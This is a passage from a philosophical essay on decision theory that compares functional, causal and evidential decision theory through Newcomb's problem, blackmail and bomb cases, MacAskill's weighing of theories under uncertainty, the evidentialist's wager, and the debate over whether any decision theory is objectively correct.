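The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the most disturbing part of the case, which is that this agent can still choose the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back. MacAskill could agree with all of Demski's explanation of why someone would want a policy of taking Left.

MacAskill also objects to the appeal to earlier credences. Someone who used to expect that she would prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found she prefers hummus, should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that the best policy all along was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. This answer works for the sandwich case because nobody was predicting her choice.

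Another commenter notes that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and she can take Right, since her procedure is responding to a different observation. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real one can't tell which of the two she is. A selfish agent would reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The commenter thinks updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to a particular person in them. That may be acceptable for a machine, but people have selfish concerns.

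### A referee's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and then published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a blackmailer will ruin you by revealing an indiscretion unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

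Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this kind of result. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, those people lose $900 on average, while people who would pay lose $1,000. So on their view, an agent should refuse even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she should pay.

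One defender replied that a person considering whether to refuse blackmail may not be real. If she would refuse, a blackmailer who predicts well would rarely have blackmailed her, so she is probably just a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

Another defender says the situations where people following FDT do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if it isn't. Schwarz agrees that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. But he would rather compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and he thinks CDT generally does better on that test. He admits he can't prove it is the better test. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only in "fair" problems, where the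 outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide, but they concede that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, suppose a rule punishes everyone who does what one particular follower of FDT would do. The rule looks unfair to her, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

Schwarz gives another case in which averages may not help. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might never have been born, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. People who follow CDT avoid this. A commenter objects that if every ancestor had reasoned the same way, the story would need an endless line of them. Schwarz replies that he meant only that the father probably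 followed FDT, and that he can't see any statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here.

Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what people want. Suppose the prisoners from the start of this report each care about the other's sentence as much as their own. If one confesses, their sentences total eight years if the other stays silent and ten if the other also confesses. If one stays silent, the total is two years if the other also stays silent and eight if the other confesses. Silence is now dominant, so CDT recommends it. Likewise, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in can refuse a blackmailer without a new decision theory. Changing what people want doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever arise in our world.

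### If a fixed procedure gave a different answer

FDT also depends on a kind of supposition that nobody fully understands. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. To evaluate two-boxing, an agent who will take one box must suppose that the function returns "two boxes" for that input, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

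Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something impossible in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By those rules, if the function returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also hold a million dollars. FDT needs suppositions from which only some conclusions follow. Schwarz also asks whether the function's answers to other problems would stay the same if it returned a different answer to this one. If not, the agent might choose an act because of what a similar act would achieve elsewhere.

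Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can reason about mathematical claims that may be false, such as the twin prime conjecture, and that an agent needs to know only how the predictor would respond to a different output. The first point is weaker than it seems, because someone reasoning about an unsettled conjecture doesn't yet know which side is impossible. A follower of FDT may be nearly certain that she will take one box, but she still has to work out what would happen if her procedure returned the opposite answer.

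Their formula avoids the problem by taking a map of the dependences as given, as CDT takes a causal diagram. Nobody knows how to discover such a map, as MacDermott and colleagues admitted, and MacAskill argues that there may be nothing to discover. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. MacAskill thinks that the choice between these descriptions depends only on how we interpret the sign, and that there is therefore no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure.

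Other predictors clearly aren't running it. For example, a predictor might check only where people are from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the natural reading of FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. The same is presumably true of Neal's predictor, which asks about height and place of birth. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. But MacAskill doubts that the appeal of one-boxing ever depended on how the predictor works, and he thinks FDT would lose much of its motivation if they did.

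He also describes a series of cases that runs from a lesion to a full predictor. In the first, a physical process makes people tend to take one box and also puts money in it. In later ones, somebody looks at the process and fills the box accordingly, at first with no idea of what it means and then with more and more understanding. At some point the advice has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Any theory that compares expected utilities will switch suddenly in some cases, so that isn't a problem in itself, but it is odd for the switch to depend on how well somebody else understands what they are doing.

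### Whether these are theories of commitment

MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. Those two are standards for judging acts, whereas most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are about which procedure it is best to run. He also finds FDT too simple as an answer to that question. No human brain could apply any of these theories all day long, and the theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If predictors had filled her boxes long ago and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

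He prefers to evaluate everything causally, including acts, characters and rules, and calls this global CDT. On this view, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a cooperative person, if other people can tell what you are like. Similarly, the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, but she acts wrongly when she pays.

A friendlier proposal is to treat these theories as accounts of commitment. People can resolve, once and for all, to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. Someone who has done this pays the driver, leaves the thousand and refuses the blackmailer. She can admit that each act is worse for her at the time and say that she is doing what her earlier self would have wanted. Critics of FDT can accept almost all of this, because it implies only that someone might have had good reason to become a person who would take the box with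 the bomb, not that taking it is rational.

This interpretation preserves most of FDT's advice, but not necessarily all of it. Under CDT, a commitment is worth making only to influence predictions that have not yet been made. The predictor in the bomb case is long dead, and if it simulated the agent before she resolved anything, she had no causal reason to make her resolution cover that case. Under FDT, she should still take Left. Kavka's toxin puzzle also suggests that a clear-headed person may be unable to make such a commitment, and whether anyone could keep one when facing a live bomb is an empirical question.

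Schwarz agrees that before the prediction it would be better to be the sort of person who leaves the thousand, and better still to have always been one, because the predictor would then very likely have supplied the million. He also allows that an engineer who wanted an agent to prosper over its lifetime might build it that way in some environments. But after the prediction, he thinks the agent should take both boxes. If it has bound itself so firmly that it can't, then by his earlier account it is an automaton carrying out a plan, and there is no choice left to assess.

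Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be satisfied with that. They reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses, and they hold that their agent doesn't need to bind herself, because she can see at the cash machine why she should pay. A causal decision theorist at the same machine thinks that paying the $1,000 can no longer gain her anything.

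## Deciding how to decide, and whether there is an answer

If the hitchhiker at the cash machine doesn't know whether FDT or CDT is right, she needs some way to choose between them. She could follow the one she thinks is most likely to be true, or the one whose followers have done best. But these are also rules for choosing, and people disagree about them too. To choose between these rules she would need another rule, and so on. If she had to settle all these questions before acting, she could never act.

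Judging the theories by how well they serve people's ends doesn't avoid the regress, because, as Pettigrew points out, such a judgment already requires an account of which means are rational to use.

### Ways to stop the regress

People do manage to decide things, so there must be some way to avoid an endless regress. One suggestion is that going up the levels eventually makes no difference. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman modelled agents who can think about what to do, about how to decide what to do, about how to decide that, and so on without limit. In his model, an agent is justified in an act if she judges it at least as good as everything else she could do, including thinking further at any level. She can therefore stop without reaching a top level, once she judges that going further isn't worth it.

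Another economist, Philip Trammell, has shown that uncertainty about the rules can sometimes shrink away by itself. Suppose an act will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1, with even chances, and the agent is torn equally between two rules for valuing it. She could take the average of the possible values, or she could be more cautious and take the midpoint between the average and the worst. Averaging gives 0.5 and caution gives 0.25, so she is now unsure which of these the act is worth. She can apply the same two rules to that uncertainty, and then to whatever uncertainty remains:

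| Level | Averaging | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach one third. So the act is worth exactly one third to her, although she is not certain of a rule at any level.

This works because both rules put the act's value strictly between the highest and lowest possibility, which some rules don't do. Suppose that at every level she has a credence of 0.01 in valuing an act by its worst possibility, and otherwise takes the average. An act with a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1, and otherwise worth 0, starts with an average of 0.99. At the next level she gives 0.99 a weight of 0.99 and 0 a weight of 0.01, which makes 0.9801, and by level 917 the value is below 0.0001. She should therefore prefer a certain 0.0001 to this act, which is absurd. If she also has some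 credence in valuing acts by their best possibility, the range never narrows. Trammell acknowledges both problems. The proof also assumes that states don't depend on acts, so it doesn't cover the dispute between CDT and EDT.

The philosopher Holly Smith, also writing in 1991, argued that deliberation can rightly stop without a further choice. A doctor who treats a bleeding patient at once hasn't compared treating him with thinking about whether to treat him. If she was right to act immediately, she was right whether or not she thought of that comparison. Smith's argument seems correct, and it removes the worry that nobody could get started. It doesn't help much with Newcomb's problem, though, because one-boxers and two-boxers can both stop deliberating, and at most one side will have reached the right answer.

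A more ambitious response is that some rule is basic, meaning that it applies to everyone, including people who doubt it or have never heard of it, and needs no support from a higher rule. Logic seems to work like this. Someone who draws a valid conclusion doesn't first have to choose the rules of inference, and someone who rejects those rules still reasons badly when she breaks them. But people can still disagree about which decision rule is basic. A causal decision theorist will say it is to choose the act with the best expected effects, and an evidentialist will name a different one.

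### Whether a mistake about rationality is irrational

If some rule is basic, then intelligent people who have studied the question and believe in the wrong one are irrational, Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point*. A false belief usually needn't be irrational. For example, a juror who sees expertly forged evidence may sensibly believe that an innocent man is guilty. But Titelbaum holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are always failures of rationality, however good the evidence for them seemed.

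The argument assumes, as most philosophers do, that it is irrational to intend an act while believing that rationality forbids you to intend it. Suppose rationality requires an agent to intend to take both boxes, but also permits her to believe that it forbids this intention. Then some state of mind includes this belief and has no rational flaw. If that state includes the intention to take both boxes, she intends something she believes rationality forbids her to intend, which is a flaw. If it doesn't, she lacks an intention that rationality requires, which is also a flaw. So rationality doesn't permit the belief. If rationality requires one-boxing instead, the same argument rules out the two-boxer's belief that rationality forbids intending to take one box.

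This is a surprisingly strong conclusion to draw from such modest premises. But Titelbaum limits the claim to truths that people can know by reasoning alone, so it doesn't imply that someone is irrational if she takes the wrong number of boxes because she misread the predictor's record.

Titelbaum considers a counterexample from Weatherson. Frances believes, correctly, that she may lie to prevent a murder. Then she goes to university, where brilliant Kantian professors argue for the opposite view much better than she can argue for her own. A man with an axe comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie, and that she should also believe it would be wrong to lie, because the experts say so. Titelbaum answers that rationality can't require both. Whatever gives Frances reason to believe the professors about lying also gives her reason to do as they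 say, and any reasons strong enough to require her to lie are also reasons to think the professors are mistaken.

This is a good answer, but it doesn't tell Frances which way to go. A student who leans towards one box and learns that most decision theorists favour two has the same difficulty. On Titelbaum's view, if two equally able people disagree about what the evidence supports, the one who reasoned correctly should stick to her view, but each will think she is the one who reasoned correctly.

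The thesis may also be narrower than it seems. Titelbaum leaves open that rationality requires only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the agent, and after more than fifty years of argument about Newcomb's problem, one could reasonably doubt that either answer meets that standard. The argument also applies only to outright belief. Someone who suspends judgment, or who favours CDT but gives EDT a credence of 0.1, hasn't made the mistake that Titelbaum describes, though she still has to choose how many boxes to take.

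### Weighing the theories against each other

Nozick returned to his problem in 1993, in *The Nature of Rationality*. He had noticed that people's answers depend on how much money is in each box, and he suggested that both ways of calculating have a legitimate claim on us. An agent should therefore combine them. With V for an act's evidential value and U for its causal utility, as before, the act's overall value is

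w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

where w is the weight that evidential reasoning deserves. Nozick said explicitly that w isn't a measure of uncertainty. On his view, neither principle is adequate alone, so giving w a value of 1 or 0 would be a mistake even for someone who knew everything about decision theory.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, uses the same sum but replaces the weight with the agent's credence that EDT is true. Philosophers often call the value of an act according to a theory its choiceworthiness, so the proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness across theories. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, taking one box is better by $799,000 according to EDT ($900,000 against $101,000) and worse by $1,000 according to CDT. If c is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest of her credence is in CDT, she should take one box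 when

799,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

which simplifies to c > 0.00125, or one in 800. So a causal decision theorist who is 99.8 per cent sure of her theory should take one box. This assumes that a dollar counts equally in both calculations.

The threshold rises with the amount in the clear box. If that box holds s dollars, the agent should take only the opaque box when her credence in EDT is above s/800,000. Almost any credence is enough when the clear box holds $1, but she needs more than one half when it holds $400,000.

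MacAskill thinks that people's intuitions follow this pattern, and gives two examples with an infallible predictor. In the first, the clear box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Leaving the gum seems obviously right. In the second, the clear box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million doses and the gum if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes seems obviously right. Neither theory gives the intuitive answer in both cases, because EDT always recommends one box and CDT always recommends two. Someone with a moderate credence in each theory gets the intuitive answer both times.

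Intuitions about the smoking lesion also change when we raise the stakes. In MacAskill's version, the lesion makes people smoke before they turn 35 and burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday. Susan has never wanted to smoke, but the day before she turns 35, she feels a slight whim to try it. Many people who would tell the original smoker to go ahead will hesitate here, although smoking still has no effect on the lesion.

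Ninan's simpler explanation may also account for these reactions. People may suspect that the choice affects what is in the box, or that smoking causes the flames. MacAskill answers that leaving the clear box still seems right if it holds ten thousand doses instead of gum, which is a lot to give up for a vague suspicion. But even a slight suspicion could justify it. Leaving the clear box gains 990,000 doses if her choice determines what is in the opaque box and loses 10,000 otherwise, so a credence of 0.01 in such an influence is enough. She would need the same credence in EDT to justify leaving the box on that basis. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether people are unsure about decision theory or about the boxes.

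MacAskill also suggests testing the theories in a case where the stakes are equal under both. Suppose the clear box holds $10, the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, and the predictor is never wrong. One-boxing is then better by $10 according to EDT and worse by $10 according to CDT. MacAskill, who used to be a firm one-boxer, has almost no inclination to take one box here. He begins to feel inclined only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the clear one, which by the formula implies a credence in EDT of about 0.05. He concludes that intuitions about Newcomb's problem give EDT very little support. But a credence of 0.05 is still forty times what an agent needs to take one box in the original problem, so a causal decision theorist who accepts this defence of her theory should take one box there, against the theory's advice.

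MacAskill's proposal and Nozick's differ in how they interpret the choice of an agent who faces the two medical cases together. According to EDT she should leave both clear boxes, and according to CDT she should take both. On either way of weighing, if neither theory has a tiny weight, she should leave the gum and take the visible million doses. This is a mistake according to both theories, since EDT implies that she shouldn't take the doses and CDT implies that she shouldn't leave the gum. Nozick considers it simply the right thing to do, whereas MacAskill allows that one of the theories may well be correct and considers this a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which. MacAskill's view seems to describe most people who hesitate better, and he can also explain why the weights have the sizes they do, which Nozick doesn't.

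### Whether uncertainty about the theory should count

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give two examples that make it hard to maintain that, instead of weighing the theories, an agent should do whatever the true one recommends, whether or not she knows which one that is.

In the first example, the clear box holds $980,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Both choices are worth exactly $990,000 by the evidential formula, but taking both boxes is better by $980,000 by the causal formula. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of EDT should surely take both, since she loses nothing if EDT is true and gains a great deal if it isn't. But if EDT is true and nothing else matters, she has no reason to prefer taking both boxes to taking one.

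In their other example, a book arrives by time machine from the year 10,000, when our descendants have discovered the correct decision theory and can explain it so clearly that everyone is convinced. The book costs $5. A potential buyer is about to choose between taking one box and taking both, with several lives at stake, and she will forget the book afterwards. It would be reckless of her not to buy it. Yet if she ought simply to act on the true theory, she shouldn't, because according to EDT it is better to take one box straight away than to pay $5 first, and according to CDT it is better to take both straight away.

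This example is especially relevant to whether anyone can choose a decision theory rationally. It seems rational to pay for arguments about which theory is true, but neither theory can explain why unless it allows that the agent might be wrong about which one is true.

### The wager

MacAskill and Vallinder's group think that an altruist should nearly always follow EDT, even if she is far more confident of CDT. They start with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box holds one dose of a cure and the opaque box holds ten or none. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives according to EDT and one fewer according to CDT. For someone with a credence of only 0.01 in EDT, that isn't quite enough:

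0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

To make one-boxing the better bet, the evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large. But the universe is so big that it probably contains many other people who reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, and so that many more people will live. The others are too far away for her to affect, so they add nothing to the causal stakes. If her choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, and 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

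The wager works only for an agent who cares about strangers. Someone who wants the cure only for her own family gets no benefit from the good choices of people in other galaxies. The wager also gives a reason to follow FDT instead of CDT, because under FDT, as under EDT, the agent takes into account others who decide as she does.

Many people will object to comparing the scales. In ethics, there is no agreed way to compare how much is at stake according to a utilitarian with how much is at stake according to someone who believes in absolute duties. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier here. Both decision theories take the agent's own values as given and disagree only about which probabilities to multiply them by, so a life should count the same in both calculations.

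The evidential stakes aren't always larger on this common scale. If they were, the scale could still be unfair to CDT. Suppose an agent can give $10,000 from the clear box to a good charity, and perhaps $20,000 from the opaque one. Her evil twin always makes the same choice as she does, but faces boxes with half as much money and gives it all to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. According to EDT, she would have $9,600 at stake without the twin, but the twin's donations halve that to $4,800. According to CDT, she has $10,000 at stake. But as MacAskill and colleagues admit, such cases are probably rare. In a large universe with many people like us, the evidential stakes will usually be far bigger.

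Even a shared scale for outcomes may not be enough. A causal decision theorist can agree that a life is worth the same in both calculations and still deny that good news about ten lives should count for as much as saving them. She needs an exchange rate between the two, and neither theory provides one. In the original problem, the rate has only a limited effect. If evidential gains count for a hundredth as much as causal ones, the credence in EDT at which she should take one box rises from about 0.001 to about 0.11.

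If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, the agent has infinitely many exact copies. MacAskill and colleagues compare her options by their expected value in larger and larger regions of space and time around her. As the region grows, the evidential stakes increase without limit, while the causal stakes stay the same. So she should take one box at any finite exchange rate, as long as her credence in EDT is above zero. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this way of comparing infinite worlds has a serious drawback. It can rank one world above another that contains exactly the same people with exactly the same welfare, merely because the people are in different places.

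This result is unsatisfying even if the cosmology is right. It implies that someone who has read every argument and become almost certain of CDT should still ignore the theory, and that no further argument for CDT could change this unless it removed her last trace of doubt. The rule of valuing acts by their worst possibility had the same problem, since a credence of 0.01 dominated the calculation. A critic can reasonably suspect that the method is flawed.

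A less extreme method, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable. This prevents a less probable theory from dominating the decision just because it assigns higher stakes. But an agent who follows this method with a credence of 0.51 in CDT would leave a million people to die for a stick of gum.

### Which theory governs the weighing

Someone who weighs the theories by her credence in each is following a rule, and she shouldn't be certain of that rule either. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume somebody will find a solution.

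They also aren't sure what "ought" means in the claim that an agent ought to hedge. With moral uncertainty, one can say that the true moral theory determines what she morally ought to do, while her uncertainty determines what it is rational for her to do. Decision theories are already about what is rational, so the two can't be separated in this way.

The dispute between cause and evidence can also return at the higher level. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who has a credence of 0.51 in EDT and 0.49 in CDT. She is almost sure that the predictor expects her to take one box. The lives she would save, in millions, are:

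| | According to EDT | According to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

With Sophie's present credences, taking both boxes is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, so taking one is slightly better. But she thinks that she is an ordinary person, and that what ordinary people do in such cases is good evidence about which theory is true. If she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 0.6, and taking both will then be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. So should she weigh the theories by the credences she has now, which is the causal way, or by those that each choice would give her, which is the evidential way? The first method leads her to take one box and the second to take both.

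MacAskill thinks this counts against evidential reasoning, because people who follow it at the higher level will foreseeably save fewer lives. One-boxers have always made the same complaint about two-boxers, that their reasoning foreseeably leads to worse results. The argument should trouble evidentialists who have relied on that complaint, but two-boxers who never accepted it can't easily use it against them.

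Such cases are very rare, since almost nothing we do is evidence about which decision theory is true. MacAskill therefore thinks that an agent who is unsure only between these two ways of weighing will nearly always get the same answer from both, and needn't move to a higher level to choose between them. When they disagree, there may be no fact about which choice is most rational. This answer is reasonable for that agent, but My Favourite Theory often disagrees with both ways of weighing, and an agent who takes it seriously still has to decide whether to hedge at all.

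### Eight ways for a theory to be better

All of this assumes that the agent is uncertain about which decision theory is correct. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is a fact about which one is correct. The essay compares arguments about decision theories to arguments about the best programming language, which have no answer until somebody says what the program is for. Similarly, nobody thinks that one mathematical model of a computer is the true one.

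The essay starts from the plausible idea that one decision theory is better than another if it leads to better results for the agent. In daily life this seems clear enough, but it could mean that:

1. if a miracle overrode an agent's nature at the moment of choice, she would do better if it made her act as the theory recommends;
2. people who in fact act as the theory recommends more often do better;
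3. people who in fact adopt or apply the theory do better;
4. if a miracle intervened when an agent's nature was forming, she would do better if it made her choices fit the theory;
5. if a miracle intervened at that earlier time, she would do better if it made her apply the theory;
6. agents whose nature inclines them to adopt the theory when they consider it do better;
7. programmers who write agents that choose as the theory recommends produce agents that do better;
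8. programmers who are inclined to accept the theory themselves produce agents that do better.

Newcomb's problem shows how much this matters. Suppose a miracle changes the agent's choice at the last moment. The predictor didn't foresee it, so the contents of the box stay the same, and she gets $1,000 more if the miracle makes her take both boxes. On this reading CDT is better. If we instead compare what actual one-boxers and two-boxers receive, one-boxers get far more, so EDT is better. Both calculations are correct answers to different questions.

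The essay goes further and says these results are true by definition. This is nearly right for CDT and the miracle but not for EDT, because the people who do best needn't be following EDT, as the case with transparent boxes shows.

Several of the other readings are also familiar. When Greene varies the theories that people follow, his comparison is close to the one in which a miracle makes an agent apply a theory from the start. The readings about programmers are about what to build. Applying a theory also differs from following its recommendations, since a demon could punish everyone who consciously applied EDT and spare people who followed its recommendations by habit.

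The essay concludes that we can't rely on our ordinary idea of a choice to decide between the readings when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible. It illustrates this with a joke theory, Floating Decision Theory, which agrees with CDT except that it tells anyone who falls off the Empire State Building to float gently down. Floating would have better results than falling, but the theory is silly because floating isn't an option. If the predictor is infallible, one of the agent's options in Newcomb's problem is also physically impossible, even though we ordinarily think of both as open.

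A commenter answers that a decision theory doesn't have to determine which options an agent has. If someone had the option of floating, perhaps because she suddenly remembered she was wearing flying boots, she should take it. This answers the joke, but it doesn't tell us what to hold fixed when we suppose that the agent takes the box she won't in fact take.

### Replies from realists

Realists think there is a correct answer, and some commenters on the essay hope we just haven't found it yet. One compares decision theory with chemistry. Before anyone knew about elements and molecules, cooks, metalworkers and alchemists thought about materials in different ways, and it might have seemed that no single account was best. Then modern chemistry turned out to be far more accurate and useful than any of them. Decision theory has also had successes, such as probability theory and utility theory,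 so there may be more to come.

The comparison with chemistry is encouraging, but chemists could test their ideas by experiment. Experiments can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because everyone already agrees about what happens to one-boxers and two-boxers. Another commenter adds that if usefulness is the standard, we should ask which theory serves some stated purpose, and anti-realists never denied that this question has an answer.

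Another realist reply uses the essay's own example. Nobody asks which model of a computer is the true one, but mathematicians can prove that some models are equivalent and that some are strictly more powerful than others. Perhaps decision theories can also be ranked, with some clearly better than others for anyone who can carry them out. That might rule out a few theories, but ranking CDT and EDT would still require a measure that both sides accept, and the eight readings suggest why they don't have one.

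Realists have a better answer than either of these, which is to reject the essay's assumption that a decision theory is better if it leads to better results. A realist can agree that "better results" has eight meanings but deny that "rational" does. As Parfit's example of Satan showed, a true theory of rationality can be a terrible one to hold. Someone who stands in front of the boxes and asks what to do wants to know which considerations are reasons for her to choose one way or the other. She isn't asking about programmers, or about which theory a miracle should have given her in childhood.

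This answer narrows the question but doesn't settle it. The two sides disagree about whether she should compare acts while holding the forecast fixed or while letting it vary with her choice. A realist who thinks one of these comparisons is correct needs to explain how we could find out which. According to the essay, somebody might discover a precise standard hidden in the way competent speakers use the word "rational", but this would be a discovery about our language, and we would do better to say exactly what we want to know.

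That last step seems too quick. When a two-boxer tells a one-boxer, "Your choice can't affect what's in the boxes," she is offering a reason, not reporting how people use a word, and the one-boxer can find it convincing or not.

### Reflection without independent facts

Someone can take such reasons seriously without believing in facts about rationality that exist independently of what anyone thinks. Similarly, many people doubt that moral truths are part of the universe without concluding that all moral opinions are equally good. A person who cares only about her neighbours can ask herself why distance should matter, and may find no answer that satisfies her.

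The same is possible with decision theory. A one-boxer who learns that EDT implies John should pay to rig a warning light may decide that she never really accepted its principle. A two-boxer may consider Carlsmith's two programs in separate rooms and find that she cares less about causal influence than she thought. Each can improve her view by working out what it implies and whether she can accept that. On this account, a principle's only authority is that it still seems compelling after such reflection.

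The drawback of the intermediate view is that two people might reflect as well as anyone could and still disagree, with neither of them mistaken. A realist will say that one of them is still wrong. Someone who holds the intermediate view has to accept that no further argument can settle the disagreement. Many philosophers will find this unsatisfying, although it would explain why this debate has lasted so long.

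### What kind of question it is

Whether we can rationally choose a decision theory depends on which of these views is right, and "choose" means something different in each.

For a realist, choosing a decision theory is a question about what to believe, and the rewards for believing one theory or another are irrelevant. Titelbaum would add that some answers are irrational to believe. But a realist can still admit that people have to act before they know which theory is true, and it makes sense to weigh the theories when acting under that uncertainty.

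According to anti-realists, the general question of which decision theory to choose has no answer. An agent can calculate which theory does best once she specifies her purpose, such as designing a program, training a population, or working out how the money would change if only her act changed. The choice of purpose is up to her, and it can be sensible or foolish given what else she wants.

On the intermediate view, people can choose a decision theory well or badly, because they can overlook implications, rely on intuitions they would give up if they knew where those came from, or accept a principle only because it gives the answer they wanted. But they can check the result only by reflecting further.

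These differences also affect how an agent can weigh the theories. An agent who gives EDT a credence of 0.05 thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that EDT is correct. If there are no facts about which theory is correct, it isn't clear what she has a credence in, and MacAskill's version of the weighing no longer makes sense as it stands. Nozick's version still makes sense because his weights never measured the chance of being right. Someone who finds both kinds of reasoning persuasive can use the weights to express how much each matters to her. She would then take the single box in Newcomb's problem whenever evidential reasoning had a weight above one in 800, and she would have no reason to buy the book from the year 10,000.
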